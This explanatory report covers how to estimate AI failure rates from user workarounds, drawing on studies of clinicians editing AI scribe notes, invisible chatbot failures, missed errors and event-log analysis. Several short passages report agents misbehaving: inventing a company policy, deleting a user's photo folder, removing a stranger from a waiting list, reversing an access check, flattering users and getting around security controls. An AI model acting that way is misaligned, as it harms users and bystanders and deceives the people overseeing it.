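Two checks give some evidence that the judges are competent. The judges identified differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from the text of conversations alone, and these differences, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone, matched public comments and release notes. In a separate comparison with human experts' opinions, more capable judges were better at finding real problems without raising false alarms, and at rating their seriousness from 0 to 7. However, OpenAI had deliberately included more bad behaviour in that test than ordinary conversations contain. When real violations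 are rarer, a judge with the same error rates will be wrong about a larger share of the violations it reports.

To test whether angry replies influenced the judges, OpenAI could hide the users' messages after each answer and ask the judges to assess the answers again. If the unhappy conversations still contained twice as many violations, the result would be more convincing. But the judges would probably miss the Excel case, because they wouldn't learn that the user had wanted to keep the rows.

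## What do clinicians' corrections of AI-written notes show?

Hospitals that use AI to write medical notes can keep both the AI's draft and the version the clinician signed. This gives them a clearer record than OpenAI had, because OpenAI had to search ordinary conversations for hints that something had gone wrong.

An ambient documentation tool, or AI scribe, drafts a note from a recording of the patient's visit. As O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *For the record*, speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript that labels each speaker. A language model then writes a draft from the transcript, and some tools also draw on the patient's health record. The clinician reviews the draft, changes it and files the final note.

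The differences between the AI's draft and the signed note are an unusually informative record. The clinician making the changes was in the room and knows roughly what the note should contain. The record also shows both the rejected text and its replacement, whereas an employer could make the same comparison for the accounts clerk's totals only by opening the clerk's spreadsheet. Clinicians are meant to edit these drafts, so their edits are corrections and not strictly workarounds. But the edits are just as hard to attribute to AI failures, because clinicians change notes for many reasons and the log contains only the changes.

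### What clinicians changed

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu et al., 2026) examined 200 notes that 73 clinicians in 33 specialties at the University of California, Irvine, produced with two commercial tools between September 2024 and August 2025. An algorithm compared each draft with the final text word by word and found 1,804 changes (855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions). The researchers grouped these into 713 edit units, each the smallest run of sentences that contained a complete change, and eight coders labelled what each unit was about.

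Tests, procedures and other orders came up in 40.0% of the units, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. (A unit could have several labels.) Far fewer units involved swapping everyday words for medical ones (7.2%) or changing how certain a statement sounded (4.1%). Clinicians therefore mostly changed medical content rather than wording.

These figures describe clinicians' edits and should not be read as error rates. One clinician changed "cramping" to "cramping at night", and another changed "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy". Both edits count as changes to clinical content, although the drafts were true but less specific. The coders had no recordings and did not check whether the draft or the final note was correct. Guo and colleagues also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the study cannot show how many drafts needed no changes.

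The labels are somewhat uncertain. The coders' average agreement was 0.568 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The coders settled their differences by discussion, but another team could easily arrive at somewhat different percentages.

### Why they changed it

For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, several of the same researchers interviewed 30 Irvine clinicians in early 2026 about why they edited the drafts. Most of the clinicians frequently used one tool, Abridge. The interviewers asked them about their own editing and showed them typical edits from the earlier research.

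| Reason for editing | Clinicians who gave it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Professional style and easier reading | 26 | Shortening drafts that were "too wordy and paragraphy" |
| Specialty detail and completeness | 25 | Adding symptoms that the patient had denied having |
| Billing, legal and evidential standards | 25 | Writing "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" |
| Accuracy | 17 | Correcting a history that gave the patient a spouse's transplant |

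Fewer clinicians cited accuracy than any other reason for their corrections, although it is the reason that points most directly to a failure. These figures count clinicians rather than edits, so accuracy may not account for the fewest corrections. The categories also overlap. A clinician who adds a symptom the patient denied having may be restoring something the patient said and the tool left out, which is also a failure.

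Many of the inaccuracies came from the recording. Accents, unclear audio and unusual drug names led to transcription errors, and the tools sometimes confused speakers. In one case, a nurse came into the room to discuss a chemotherapy order for another patient, and the tool included their discussion in the draft.

Other edits would have been needed even if the tool had recorded every word correctly. A neurosurgeon described making sure the note included how many weeks of physical therapy a patient had tried, because insurers require this before they approve an operation. An oncologist had to list more detail for billing than anyone would naturally say to a patient.

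The interviews make these explanations credible, but they cannot show why a clinician made any particular edit in the 200 notes. The Irvine clinicians described their habits and interpreted examples, whereas Adelman and colleagues had asked about specific orders within hours.

### Sorting edits into failure, missing context and preference

One Irvine draft gave a patient's dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed this to 500 mg. The draft's wording was almost certainly an AI failure, because a pump is not a meaningful dose of Keppra. The recording could show whether the tool misheard the dose or invented one.

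*Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 17 family physicians in Toronto and observation of five of them, describes an edit that supplied missing context. A physician had told a patient about a lump that needed further investigation, and later added to the note, "Large, non-mobile, fixed-to-chest mass is concerning", a description the physician would never have given to the patient. The tool could not have recorded words that the physician had deliberately left unspoken, but in a log the addition would look just like the repair of an omission.

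Another Irvine clinician changed "right arm" to "R arm", which is a preference. The edit makes no medical difference, and a colleague might prefer the longer form.

These three are fairly easy to sort, but one very common kind of edit is harder. When a clinician changes "due to" to "likely due to", the tool may have dropped a qualification that the clinician had spoken. One of the Irvine interviewees complained that after saying "possibly", "the AI writes it as if it's definitive". But the clinician may also have had a doubt and not voiced it, or may add "likely" to every diagnosis as legal protection. The logged edit would be identical in all three cases.

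Larger samples do not make clear what clinicians' corrections show. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 62,811 pairs of draft and final note sections in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*. In 6,568 of them, clinicians had changed the hedging within a rewritten sentence. The edits made the wording less certain in 52% of these sections and more certain in 38%. Clinicians most often replaced "likely" with "possibly".

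This only loosely fits the complaint that the tools are overconfident. The rewritten passages contained 49% more hedging terms than the originals but were also about 43% longer, so the number of hedging terms per hundred words barely changed. And if clinicians made more than a third of these sections more certain, a vendor that added "likely" everywhere would create new work for them.

The model often lacks context that the clinician has. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 visits for which clinicians had edited the assessment and plan, the part of the note that contains their diagnosis and next steps. It estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one ungrounded edit, a clinical change that nothing in the model's input supported. An AI tagger flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers checked 20 cases by hand and confirmed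 80% of them. Multiplying the two percentages gives 45.6%.

With 20 checks, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 54%, or higher if the tagger missed some. Several of the researchers worked at Abridge, which has an interest in showing that not all edits are caused by its model's errors. Clinicians record their own judgement in the assessment, so other parts of the note may contain fewer such edits. Even at about 32%, it would be unsafe to assume that every addition is something the tool wrongly left out.

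### Speaking for the microphone

Some clinicians prevent errors by changing how they speak during visits. Guo and colleagues found that many clinicians at Irvine had done this. When a patient points to a rash on the right arm, one clinician says the location aloud. Others name each step of an examination as they perform it, or finish the visit by summarising the plan for each problem.

Physicians in Toronto did much the same. One had to ask patients where "here" was because "the microphone doesn't understand". When a patient said "it hurts here", another replied "right there on your medial left knee", and joked that patients must find this a little crazy.

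Unlike editing the draft, saying aloud what the tool cannot see is a workaround, because it makes up for the tool's inability to see. If the workaround succeeds, the draft is correct and needs no edit. A log would therefore show fewer corrections as clinicians became better at describing things aloud, even if the tool had not improved.

The habit can help patients. Ten of the 17 Toronto physicians said the scribe led them to explain more, for example by talking through an examination they would once have done in silence. But one disliked listing aloud all the absent signs, which mattered for the note but not to the patient. In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation in England, some clinicians thought that voicing their reasoning was good practice, while others found that it disrupted the way they normally talked to patients.

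The log can also miss some corrections. Some of the Toronto physicians told the scribe to revise its own draft, for instance to fix the patient's gender, before moving the note into the health record. If the hospital saves only the revised draft, the comparison will not include the mistake. Researchers learned about these habits by watching physicians and asking them questions, as in the barcode study.

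### Why the amount of editing is a poor measure

A hospital could track how much of each draft its clinicians change without recording why. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports both this figure and clinicians' own judgements of errors from a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis. The vendor supplied the share of words changed for 960 notes. The median was 9.0%, and clinicians left 14.9% of the notes unchanged.

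The specialty that edited AI drafts the most did not report the most errors. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% in family practice. But they reported no errors in the 26 drafts they assessed, while family physicians found errors in some of theirs. The editing figures and the assessments cover different sets of notes, and only three ear, nose and throat specialists took part.

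The amount of editing depends heavily on the clinician. Average changes at Davis ranged from 1.9% of words for one physician to 69.3% for another. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how clinicians at Irvine changed the everyday and technical medical terms in their drafts. They sorted 207 clinicians into 175 moderate editors, 28 who made far larger changes and four who changed practically nothing. Specialty did not clearly explain the differences. If several heavy editors joined a department, its edit rate would rise even if the tool stayed the same.

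Even the direction of editing varies. In the Irvine data, the final notes contained more than a quarter fewer of these terms than the drafts. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians added 18,140 words to 248 notes and deleted only 2,274. Different tools or different local expectations of what a note should contain may explain part of this contrast. A vendor that shortened its drafts because of the Irvine result could make them worse for the emergency department.

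### Labelling a sample by reason

Edit logs are much more useful once someone labels a sample of the edits by reason. A hospital could randomly select notes, including unedited ones, and ask each clinician about every change on the day of the visit. Most changes would have one of four reasons: the tool recorded something wrongly, it left out something that was said, the clinician added something nobody had said aloud, or the clinician wanted different wording for style, billing or liability.

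The hospital could then estimate how many failures clinicians correct per hundred notes, and compare that rate across tools, specialties or software versions. It could also calculate the PPV of each visible kind of change, which might be high for altered doses and low for added qualifiers. These figures would not count errors that clinicians fail to correct.

The Davis pilot suggests that clinicians can supply such labels quickly. Physicians there assessed 356 drafts, usually on the day of the visit, and took a median of 38 seconds to enter each assessment. They reported omissions in 18.0% of the drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and information that was real but wrongly included or misattributed in 9.3%. In 5.3% they found an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. However, the survey defined an omission as anything the physician would have included, so that category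 mixes the tool's failures with missing context and personal taste. Most physicians also completed fewer than the 20 assessments the project requested.

Clinicians' answers need some checking against the recording, because clinicians don't always know what was said during the visit. A Toronto physician who found an unfamiliar detail in a draft thought it about equally likely that the tool had made it up or that the patient had said it and the physician had missed it. Some products delete the audio automatically, so these checks have to happen soon after the visit.

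An AI tagger could extend the labels to more notes, but it is better at some distinctions than others. Jeong and colleagues tested their tagger on simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries. It agreed with experts in 18 of 24 cases on whether an edit changed clinical content. For one model's drafts, it agreed with them in 117 of 150 cases on whether the patient's earlier notes supported the edit. It agreed in only 13 of 25 cases on whether an edit reflected a general improvement or a personal preference.

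The labels matter even more if a vendor uses the edits to train its model. Jeong and colleagues trained three small language models on the simulated edits. Models trained on every edit learned to add details that the patient's earlier notes did not support, much as clinicians add things they know from elsewhere. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients and judged the untrained model's version better supported for eight. After the researchers removed the ungrounded edits from the training data, the trained model's summaries were at least as well supported as the untrained model's for nine of the ten.

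## Why do many AI failures leave no workaround?

Clinicians' edits cannot reveal errors that the clinicians missed. The same problem arises with other AI assistants. One large study suggests that users don't visibly react to most of these assistants' failures.

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who received free access in return for letting researchers release their conversations without identifying details. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged that something had gone wrong in 62,557 of them (63%). It classified a failure as visible if the user reacted to it, for example by correcting ChatGPT or repeating the request, and invisible if the user did not. Of the conversations with failures,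 79% had only invisible ones, 12% only visible ones and 9% both.

In the most common pattern, the user stopped writing before reaching their goal. In the next most common, ChatGPT gave a plausible answer to a question the user hadn't asked.

Like other conversation data, these chats don't show what users did elsewhere. If the accounts clerk accepted a wrong total and then corrected it in a spreadsheet, the failure would count as invisible. The 79% is therefore the share of failures that a provider could not have detected from users' messages, and an unknown number of those failures did lead to workarounds outside the chat.

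Many users also had no opportunity to react in the chat, because 63% of the conversations contained only one request and its answer. In longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%, which is still high given that these users wrote again.

Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single requests to four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to see whether they fail in the same way. Of the original answers, 41.7% were failures, compared with under 10% of the new ones. (The 41.7% comes from a separate sample, so it is not comparable with the 63%.) Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but no user read the new answers, so nobody could have objected to them. The experiment is good evidence that newer models handle old requests better, but it can't show how today's users react to failures.

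The labels are uncertain. Three AI models first tagged each turn with signals such as "factual error" or "user expresses frustration", and Opus then classified the conversation from a summary of the tags, without reading the conversation. Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of these classifications, but both used the same summary. When they read the conversations instead, they disagreed in 22% of cases about whether there had been any failure. They agreed only 49% of the time on whether the user had left unsatisfied, which is hard to tell because satisfied users also stop writing. Potts and Sudhof read samples by hand to define their categories, but they do not report how often people agreed with the final labels.

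### Errors that look right

Experiments with known errors give firmer evidence that users miss errors. In 2025 Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Only five physicians flagged it. Each error was missed by at least 65% of the physicians. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that only one physician dealt with all four.

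Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error. A hospital that took an edit as a sign of careful review would have been wrong about these replies.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the tool's performance. The researchers suspected automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it usually works. A related problem is automation bias, in which people tend to follow a computer's suggestion over their own judgement. The experiment did not vary the share of faulty drafts, so it could not test whether the sound drafts had made the physicians less careful. The patients were also fictitious, which may have affected how carefully the physicians read.

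Physicians in Seoul did better with a more obvious error. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians edited AI-drafted discharge notes for 50 past cases. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians removed these details, and the least experienced left them in. However, all six were unusually well prepared to spot the error because they had written their own notes on the same cases without AI, finishing about an hour before they began editing.

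The AI had also left something out of six drafts. Song and colleagues checked the 36 notes that the physicians had written by hand for those cases and found that 21 omitted the same item. They concluded that the missing details were probably not critical to safety. A physician who wouldn't have thought to include a detail is also unlikely to add it to a draft, so edits are a poor way to discover this kind of omission.

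### Checks that miss the fault

Some users do check the output and still miss the error. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the required test did not detect, and the researchers had warned participants that the test covered only basic functions. The 71 tasks with such a defect ended as follows:

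| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required test | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants made some extra check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but 43 defects remained. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

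One defect was in the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges, which ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge did not reveal the fault, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. The clerk's spreadsheet could fail in the same way. If the clerk's formula and the assistant both overlook a credit note, the totals will match and the double-check will appear to confirm a wrong figure.

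The share of defects participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

### Trust in an official tool

People may check answers less when their employer, bank or hospital provides the assistant. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, argue that an organisation that promotes a tool as reliable or already vetted invites users to treat its answers as checked. Some subpostmasters similarly paid shortfalls because they assumed the Horizon computer system was right. But Blanchard and colleagues found few studies of such tools in real use, and say researchers have not yet established whether official backing makes people less careful.

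Their review shows that doubt often fails to change behaviour. In one trial, medical students who saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice about as readily as students who saw no warning. In another study, warnings about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. Telling users where a system tends to fail worked better and helped them detect errors in three kinds of task. A deployer that warned clerks about credit notes might therefore see more corrections than one that told them to verify everything.

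When users do react to an official assistant's mistake, they may blame something else. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI support agent at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. The agent answered customers under the name "Sam" and blamed a login bug on a nonexistent policy allowing only one device. Customers complained publicly, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Those cancellations would have looked to an analyst like objections to the policy, with no indication that an AI had invented it.

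### Too little time, skill or information

A thorough check takes time. In the programming experiment, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. In separate interviews, regular AI users told Dissanayake and colleagues that they checked less when in a hurry or when they thought the task was unimportant.

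More skilled programmers also fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. If two departments used the same assistant, the more expert department might well make more corrections and so appear to have the worse assistant.

People may be less able to check an AI's answer when the problem is harder. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people at an academic institute three times over about six months. They remained confident that their AI-assisted solutions were correct, but on harder problems they were less confident that they could prove it. Their accuracy on test questions fell from 95.2% at the simplest level to 47.8% at the most complex. Corrections may therefore be scarce on the tasks where errors are most common.

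People also need to find out that an answer was wrong before they can learn to distrust its source. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a model that had been wrong in the last four trials was as persuasive as one that had been right. In the final trials, which gave no feedback, models changed 89% of the answers participants had been unsure of and 44% of those they had been confident in. People who use an assistant at work may wait months to learn whether an answer was right, or never find out.

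### Failures that please the user or harm someone else

Users have no reason to work around a bad answer that they like. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents about 23 kinds of failure, with each person rating five. Of the 16 people asked about agents that were too positive towards them, 13 had experienced it. But nobody mentioned excessive positivity when the researchers had earlier asked all 73 to describe an occasion when an agent let them down. Each person described only one occasion, so a mild annoyance was unlikely to come up. Even so, the result suggests that people can recognise flattery when it is described to them without treating it as a fault that needs correcting.

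In other cases the assistant harms somebody who isn't using it. The patient who receives a wrong reply from a physician sees only the reply. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while exploring a booking system to see what it could do, and then could not restore the person's place. That person had never used the agent and had no way to correct it.

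Sometimes an outsider finds the error. Deloitte used GPT-4o to help produce a report for an Australian government department, and the report contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm identified them after publication. Edits made inside Deloitte could not have revealed these errors, because its staff had let them through.

These cases come from a collection of 695 publicly reported incidents. In 152 of them, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. That count is weak evidence of how often such failures happen, because an incident could enter the collection only after someone discovered it.

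### Work the user never inspects

An agent may take dozens of steps between a request and a result, and many users look only at the result. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* would give an agent a task, do something else and come back to see what it had built. Another rarely looked at the agent's work unless something was broken.

Users can then miss faults in the intermediate steps. In one incident described by Wang and colleagues, a user asked Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on a computer, to clean up a desktop. The user couldn't see which files it was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. The user at least had a strong reason to notice that the folder was gone. In another incident, a coding agent from the company Lovable reversed the logic of an access check, so the check admitted the people it should have blocked. More than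 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

The failures that people consider most serious may be the hardest to see. Across the 23 kinds of failure in the survey by Mittal and colleagues, the more severe a failure seemed, the less noticeable people expected it to be (rank correlation −0.61). Participants rated agents getting around security controls as one of the most severe failures, and only 5 of the 17 people asked about it had experienced it. The behaviour may be rare, or it may usually go unnoticed. Unfamiliarity may also explain part of the correlation, since people who had not experienced a failure tended to rate it as both more serious and harder to notice.

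### Which failures can workarounds reveal?

Workarounds are most likely to reveal a failure when the user sees the output, can tell what it should have been and has a reason to correct it. A misread invoice total can meet all three conditions, as did the splint that nobody had applied. Failures of conduct, such as flattery or a false report of finished work, meet them less often. A deployer can look for these failures directly by auditing an agent's actions, testing its answers against known facts or asking the people its work affects.

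Even when users can catch an AI's errors, workarounds may fall either because there are fewer errors or because users notice fewer of them. The same is true of retracted hospital orders. Suppose an assistant produces 100 wrong totals a month and clerks correct 50 of them. If a year later they correct only 25 a month, the assistant may be making fewer errors, or the clerks may be missing more of them.

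| | Wrong totals | Share caught | Corrections | Errors left in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Later, with a better assistant | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Later, with less vigilant clerks | 100 | 25% | 25 | 75 |

Both later cases have the same number of corrections, but the number of errors left in the accounts has halved in one and risen by half in the other.

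Both explanations are plausible. Newer models made far fewer errors on the old ChatGPT requests, but some evidence also suggests that people quickly become less careful. In the programming experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly. When one correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect, they caught only 1 of 11. The second group had just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. One interviewee described the same change over a longer period, from examining an agent's work at first to leaving it to work on its own once it seemed reliable.

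Users may also lose the skill to notice errors. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of several colonoscopy centres where doctors began using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain the drop.

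The two explanations can both be true, since a more reliable assistant gives its users less reason to check. Counting double-checks as well as corrections would not fully distinguish them. In the programming experiment, participants made extra checks in about 92% of the hidden-defect tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, but the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They saw their first-round results before the second round, and their later checks were better targeted. A deployer can only tell whether users are missing more errors by independently checking the output they accepted.

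A rise in workarounds can also be misleading, because users may become more demanding. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined 1,260,967 votes that people cast on pairs of unchanged models between May 2023 and August 2024, without knowing which models they were judging, and concludes that the voters' standards rose. Users with rising standards could start correcting answers they once accepted, even if the assistant hadn't changed.

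## How can a failure rate be estimated from workarounds?

To estimate a failure rate from a count of workarounds, an analyst has to find suitable traces and measure how often they appear in sessions with failures and in sessions without failures.

### Finding workarounds in event logs

Business software keeps an event log, a list of who did what, when, and in which case. Process mining is the analysis of these logs to reconstruct how people really did the work. In *A process mining-based analysis of business process work-arounds*, Outmazgin and Soffer (2014) took six kinds of deliberate deviation that employees had described in 25 interviews, worked out what each would look like in a log, then searched two years of records of five purchasing processes in three organisations. Four kinds had a recognisable pattern, and each of these has a rough equivalent for an AI assistant.

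| Pattern in the purchasing logs | Share of cases, lowest to highest process | Possible equivalent for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A step occurs although the steps that should precede it never happened | 5.1–75.3% | A user files a summary without opening the required review screen |
| Someone changes data after a decision based on it, and nobody decides again | 1.3–25.0% | A clerk accepts a total and later overwrites it |
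| Someone performs a step outside their role | 2.7–24.4% | A colleague finishes a task that belongs to the assistant's user |
| A very long step precedes one that is implausibly short | 4.1–68.1% | Nothing happens for an hour, then a user accepts 20 summaries in a minute |

The other two kinds had no general pattern. An employee who splits a large purchase to stay below the threshold for extra approval creates several ordinary orders. A secretary who registers a fictitious student to book an interview creates a record that looks real to anyone who doesn't know the code that marks it.

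The percentages include any innocent case that fits a pattern. Outmazgin and Soffer considered one innocent explanation, that staff who approved purchases outside their role were standing in for absent colleagues. Those approvals would probably have fallen within a few short periods, but in the log they examined, one employee's were scattered over the two years. Staff bypassed a step more often when it took up more of the process's total time (correlation 0.61 across 20 steps), so many of these workarounds may have been responses to delay rather than to wrong information.

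*Seeing the Signs of Workarounds* (Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues, 2021) combined qualitative and quantitative methods to detect nurses' deviations from prescribed processes. The SWORD framework (Semi-automated WORkaround Detection) uses 22 general patterns, such as unexpected activities and unusual durations, to find possible workarounds, and someone who knows the work then judges each candidate. *Forging the LongSWORD* (Löhr, Bartelheimer and colleagues, 2024) added two patterns and tested the set at two German companies. At a manufacturer of safety equipment, 15 patterns produced candidates, and experts confirmed workarounds for seven of them. At a fuel company, six patterns produced candidates, and experts confirmed workarounds for one. Most of the fuel company's false alarms were rare cases that staff had handled as intended.

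Löhr and colleagues also describe how one workaround can cause another. Under pressure from urgent orders, the manufacturer's staff used material without booking it out of stock. The stock records became unreliable, so staff ordered extra material as a reserve. An analyst who treated the two habits as separate evidence of faults would count the same cause twice.

To catch workarounds that have become the normal pattern, Löhr and colleagues suggest watching for gradual changes in overall measures, such as how long orders take. Workarounds can also make the log wrong. The manufacturer's staff recorded some urgent orders only after finishing them, which made the timestamps meaningless. *Workarounds as a Cause of Mismatches in Business Processes*, a study of 13 workarounds in four organisations, also found that workarounds made logs differ from the work actually done.

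### Exports, repeated queries and reversals

An assistant's log can support the same kind of search if it records the user, the session, the time and the action. Three events are promising, but each needs a condition that excludes ordinary use.

An export is stronger evidence of an AI failure if the user changes the exported figure soon afterwards, which the deployer can detect only by linking the assistant's log to the spreadsheet's edit history. A repeated query is stronger evidence if the user restates a condition that the previous answer ignored. Undoing an accepted change is stronger evidence if the user then does the same task by hand, because a user who only undoes the change may have decided that the task was unnecessary.

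Adding conditions to a trace reduces false alarms but also discards real failures. Suppose the accounts department holds 10,000 sessions with its assistant in a quarter, of which 400 (4%) fail and 9,600 are sound. The table compares a broad trace (any double-check) with a narrow one (a pasted total that the user changes within ten minutes).

| | Any double-check | Pasted total changed within ten minutes |
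|---|---|---|
| Share of failures that leave the trace | 30% | 10% |
| Share of sound sessions that leave it | 10% | 0.1% |
| Failures flagged | 120 | 40 |
| Sound sessions flagged | 960 | about 10 |
| PPV | 11% | 81% |

Users are three times as likely to double-check a failed session as a sound one, yet eight in nine double-checks are of sound sessions, because those are much more common. The narrow trace is far better for choosing which sessions to investigate, as retract-and-reorder was for hospital orders. But it flags only 40 of the 400 failures, so its count does not measure the total number of failures.

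### Working back to the failure rate

Every flagged session is either a failure that left the trace or a sound session that left it anyway. Let p be the failure rate, s the sensitivity of the trace and f its false-alarm rate. The share of all sessions that leave the trace, r, is then:

r = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to correct the results of screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI models that grade answers and estimates s and f from a sample with known labels.

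In the example, users double-check 1,080 of the 10,000 sessions, so r is 10.8%. The formula gives (10.8 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 0.8 / 20, which is the correct 4%.

However, the estimate depends on the gap of 0.8 percentage points between r and f. If the analyst guesses that f is 9% instead of 10%, the estimate becomes 1.8 / 21, or 8.6%, more than twice the true rate. A guess of 11% gives about −1.1%, which is impossible. As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out, the estimate is negative whenever the observed rate is lower than the false-alarm rate.

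The narrow trace is much less vulnerable to this mistake. Its observed rate is about 0.5%, and an analyst who put f at 0.09% instead of 0.1% would still estimate a failure rate of 4.1%. The estimate is more vulnerable to an error in s. If the analyst believed that the trace caught 5% of failures when it caught 10%, the estimate would double to about 8%.

Chance adds further uncertainty. Even if the analyst knew s and f exactly, 10,000 sessions would give a 95% range of roughly 1% to 7% with the broad trace and 2.6% to 5.4% with the narrow one. Any noise added to protect privacy would widen these ranges.

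The reported range should also reflect the uncertainty in s and f. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. To account for uncertainty, the researchers recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time randomly redrawing the set of 82 papers and the two accuracy figures. They redrew whole papers rather than single pairs to allow for similarities between pairs from the same paper. The accounts department should likewise redraw whole users, since one clerk who checks everything can account for hundreds of flags.

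No correction helps if the trace doesn't respond to failures at all. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) tested an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, although human review confirmed 23 defects in them. The gate reacted only when the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule, so it could not detect defects such as an item that the agent wrongly treated as being in the cart. Putting a flag rate of zero into the formula gives a failure rate of zero or less. A department whose log contains no exports should therefore check that the software records exports before concluding that nobody needed one.

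### Reusing the rates elsewhere

To measure s and f, someone has to label sessions as failed or sound, and failures are rare. A random sample of 1,000 sessions would contain about 40 failures. If 12 of those had the trace, the estimate of s would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 44%.

The same 1,000 labels also give the failure rate directly, as 4% plus or minus 1.2 percentage points, which is more precise than the corrected estimate from all 10,000 sessions. The formula is therefore unnecessary for the labelled period. It saves work only if the analyst can reuse s and f for other months or departments, where their values may differ.

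*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a comparison of two models that favoured the less accurate one, with high confidence, because the same rates were reused for both. AI judges had marked the models' answers to biology questions, and they were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. With Mistral Large as the judge, s − f was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for Gemma 3.

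Comparing departments can produce the same reversal. Suppose the payroll department's assistant fails in 6% of sessions, and payroll staff double-check 30% of failed sessions but only 9% of sound ones, which comes to 10.3% of all sessions. An analyst who applied the accounts department's double-checking rates would estimate that payroll's assistant fails in 1.3% of sessions, and would wrongly rank it as more reliable than the accounts department's assistant.

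### Estimating failures that nobody flagged

If someone confirms which flagged sessions are real failures, the analyst no longer needs f. The example has 120 confirmed failures. If users double-check 30% of all failures (s = 0.3), the total is 120 / 0.3, or 400. The analyst still needs s, and can get it from a second source of confirmed failures.

This is the idea behind capture-recapture, which ecologists developed to count wild animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see what share of a later catch is marked. Here, the failures found by users' double-checks are the first catch, and those found by an independent audit are the later one.

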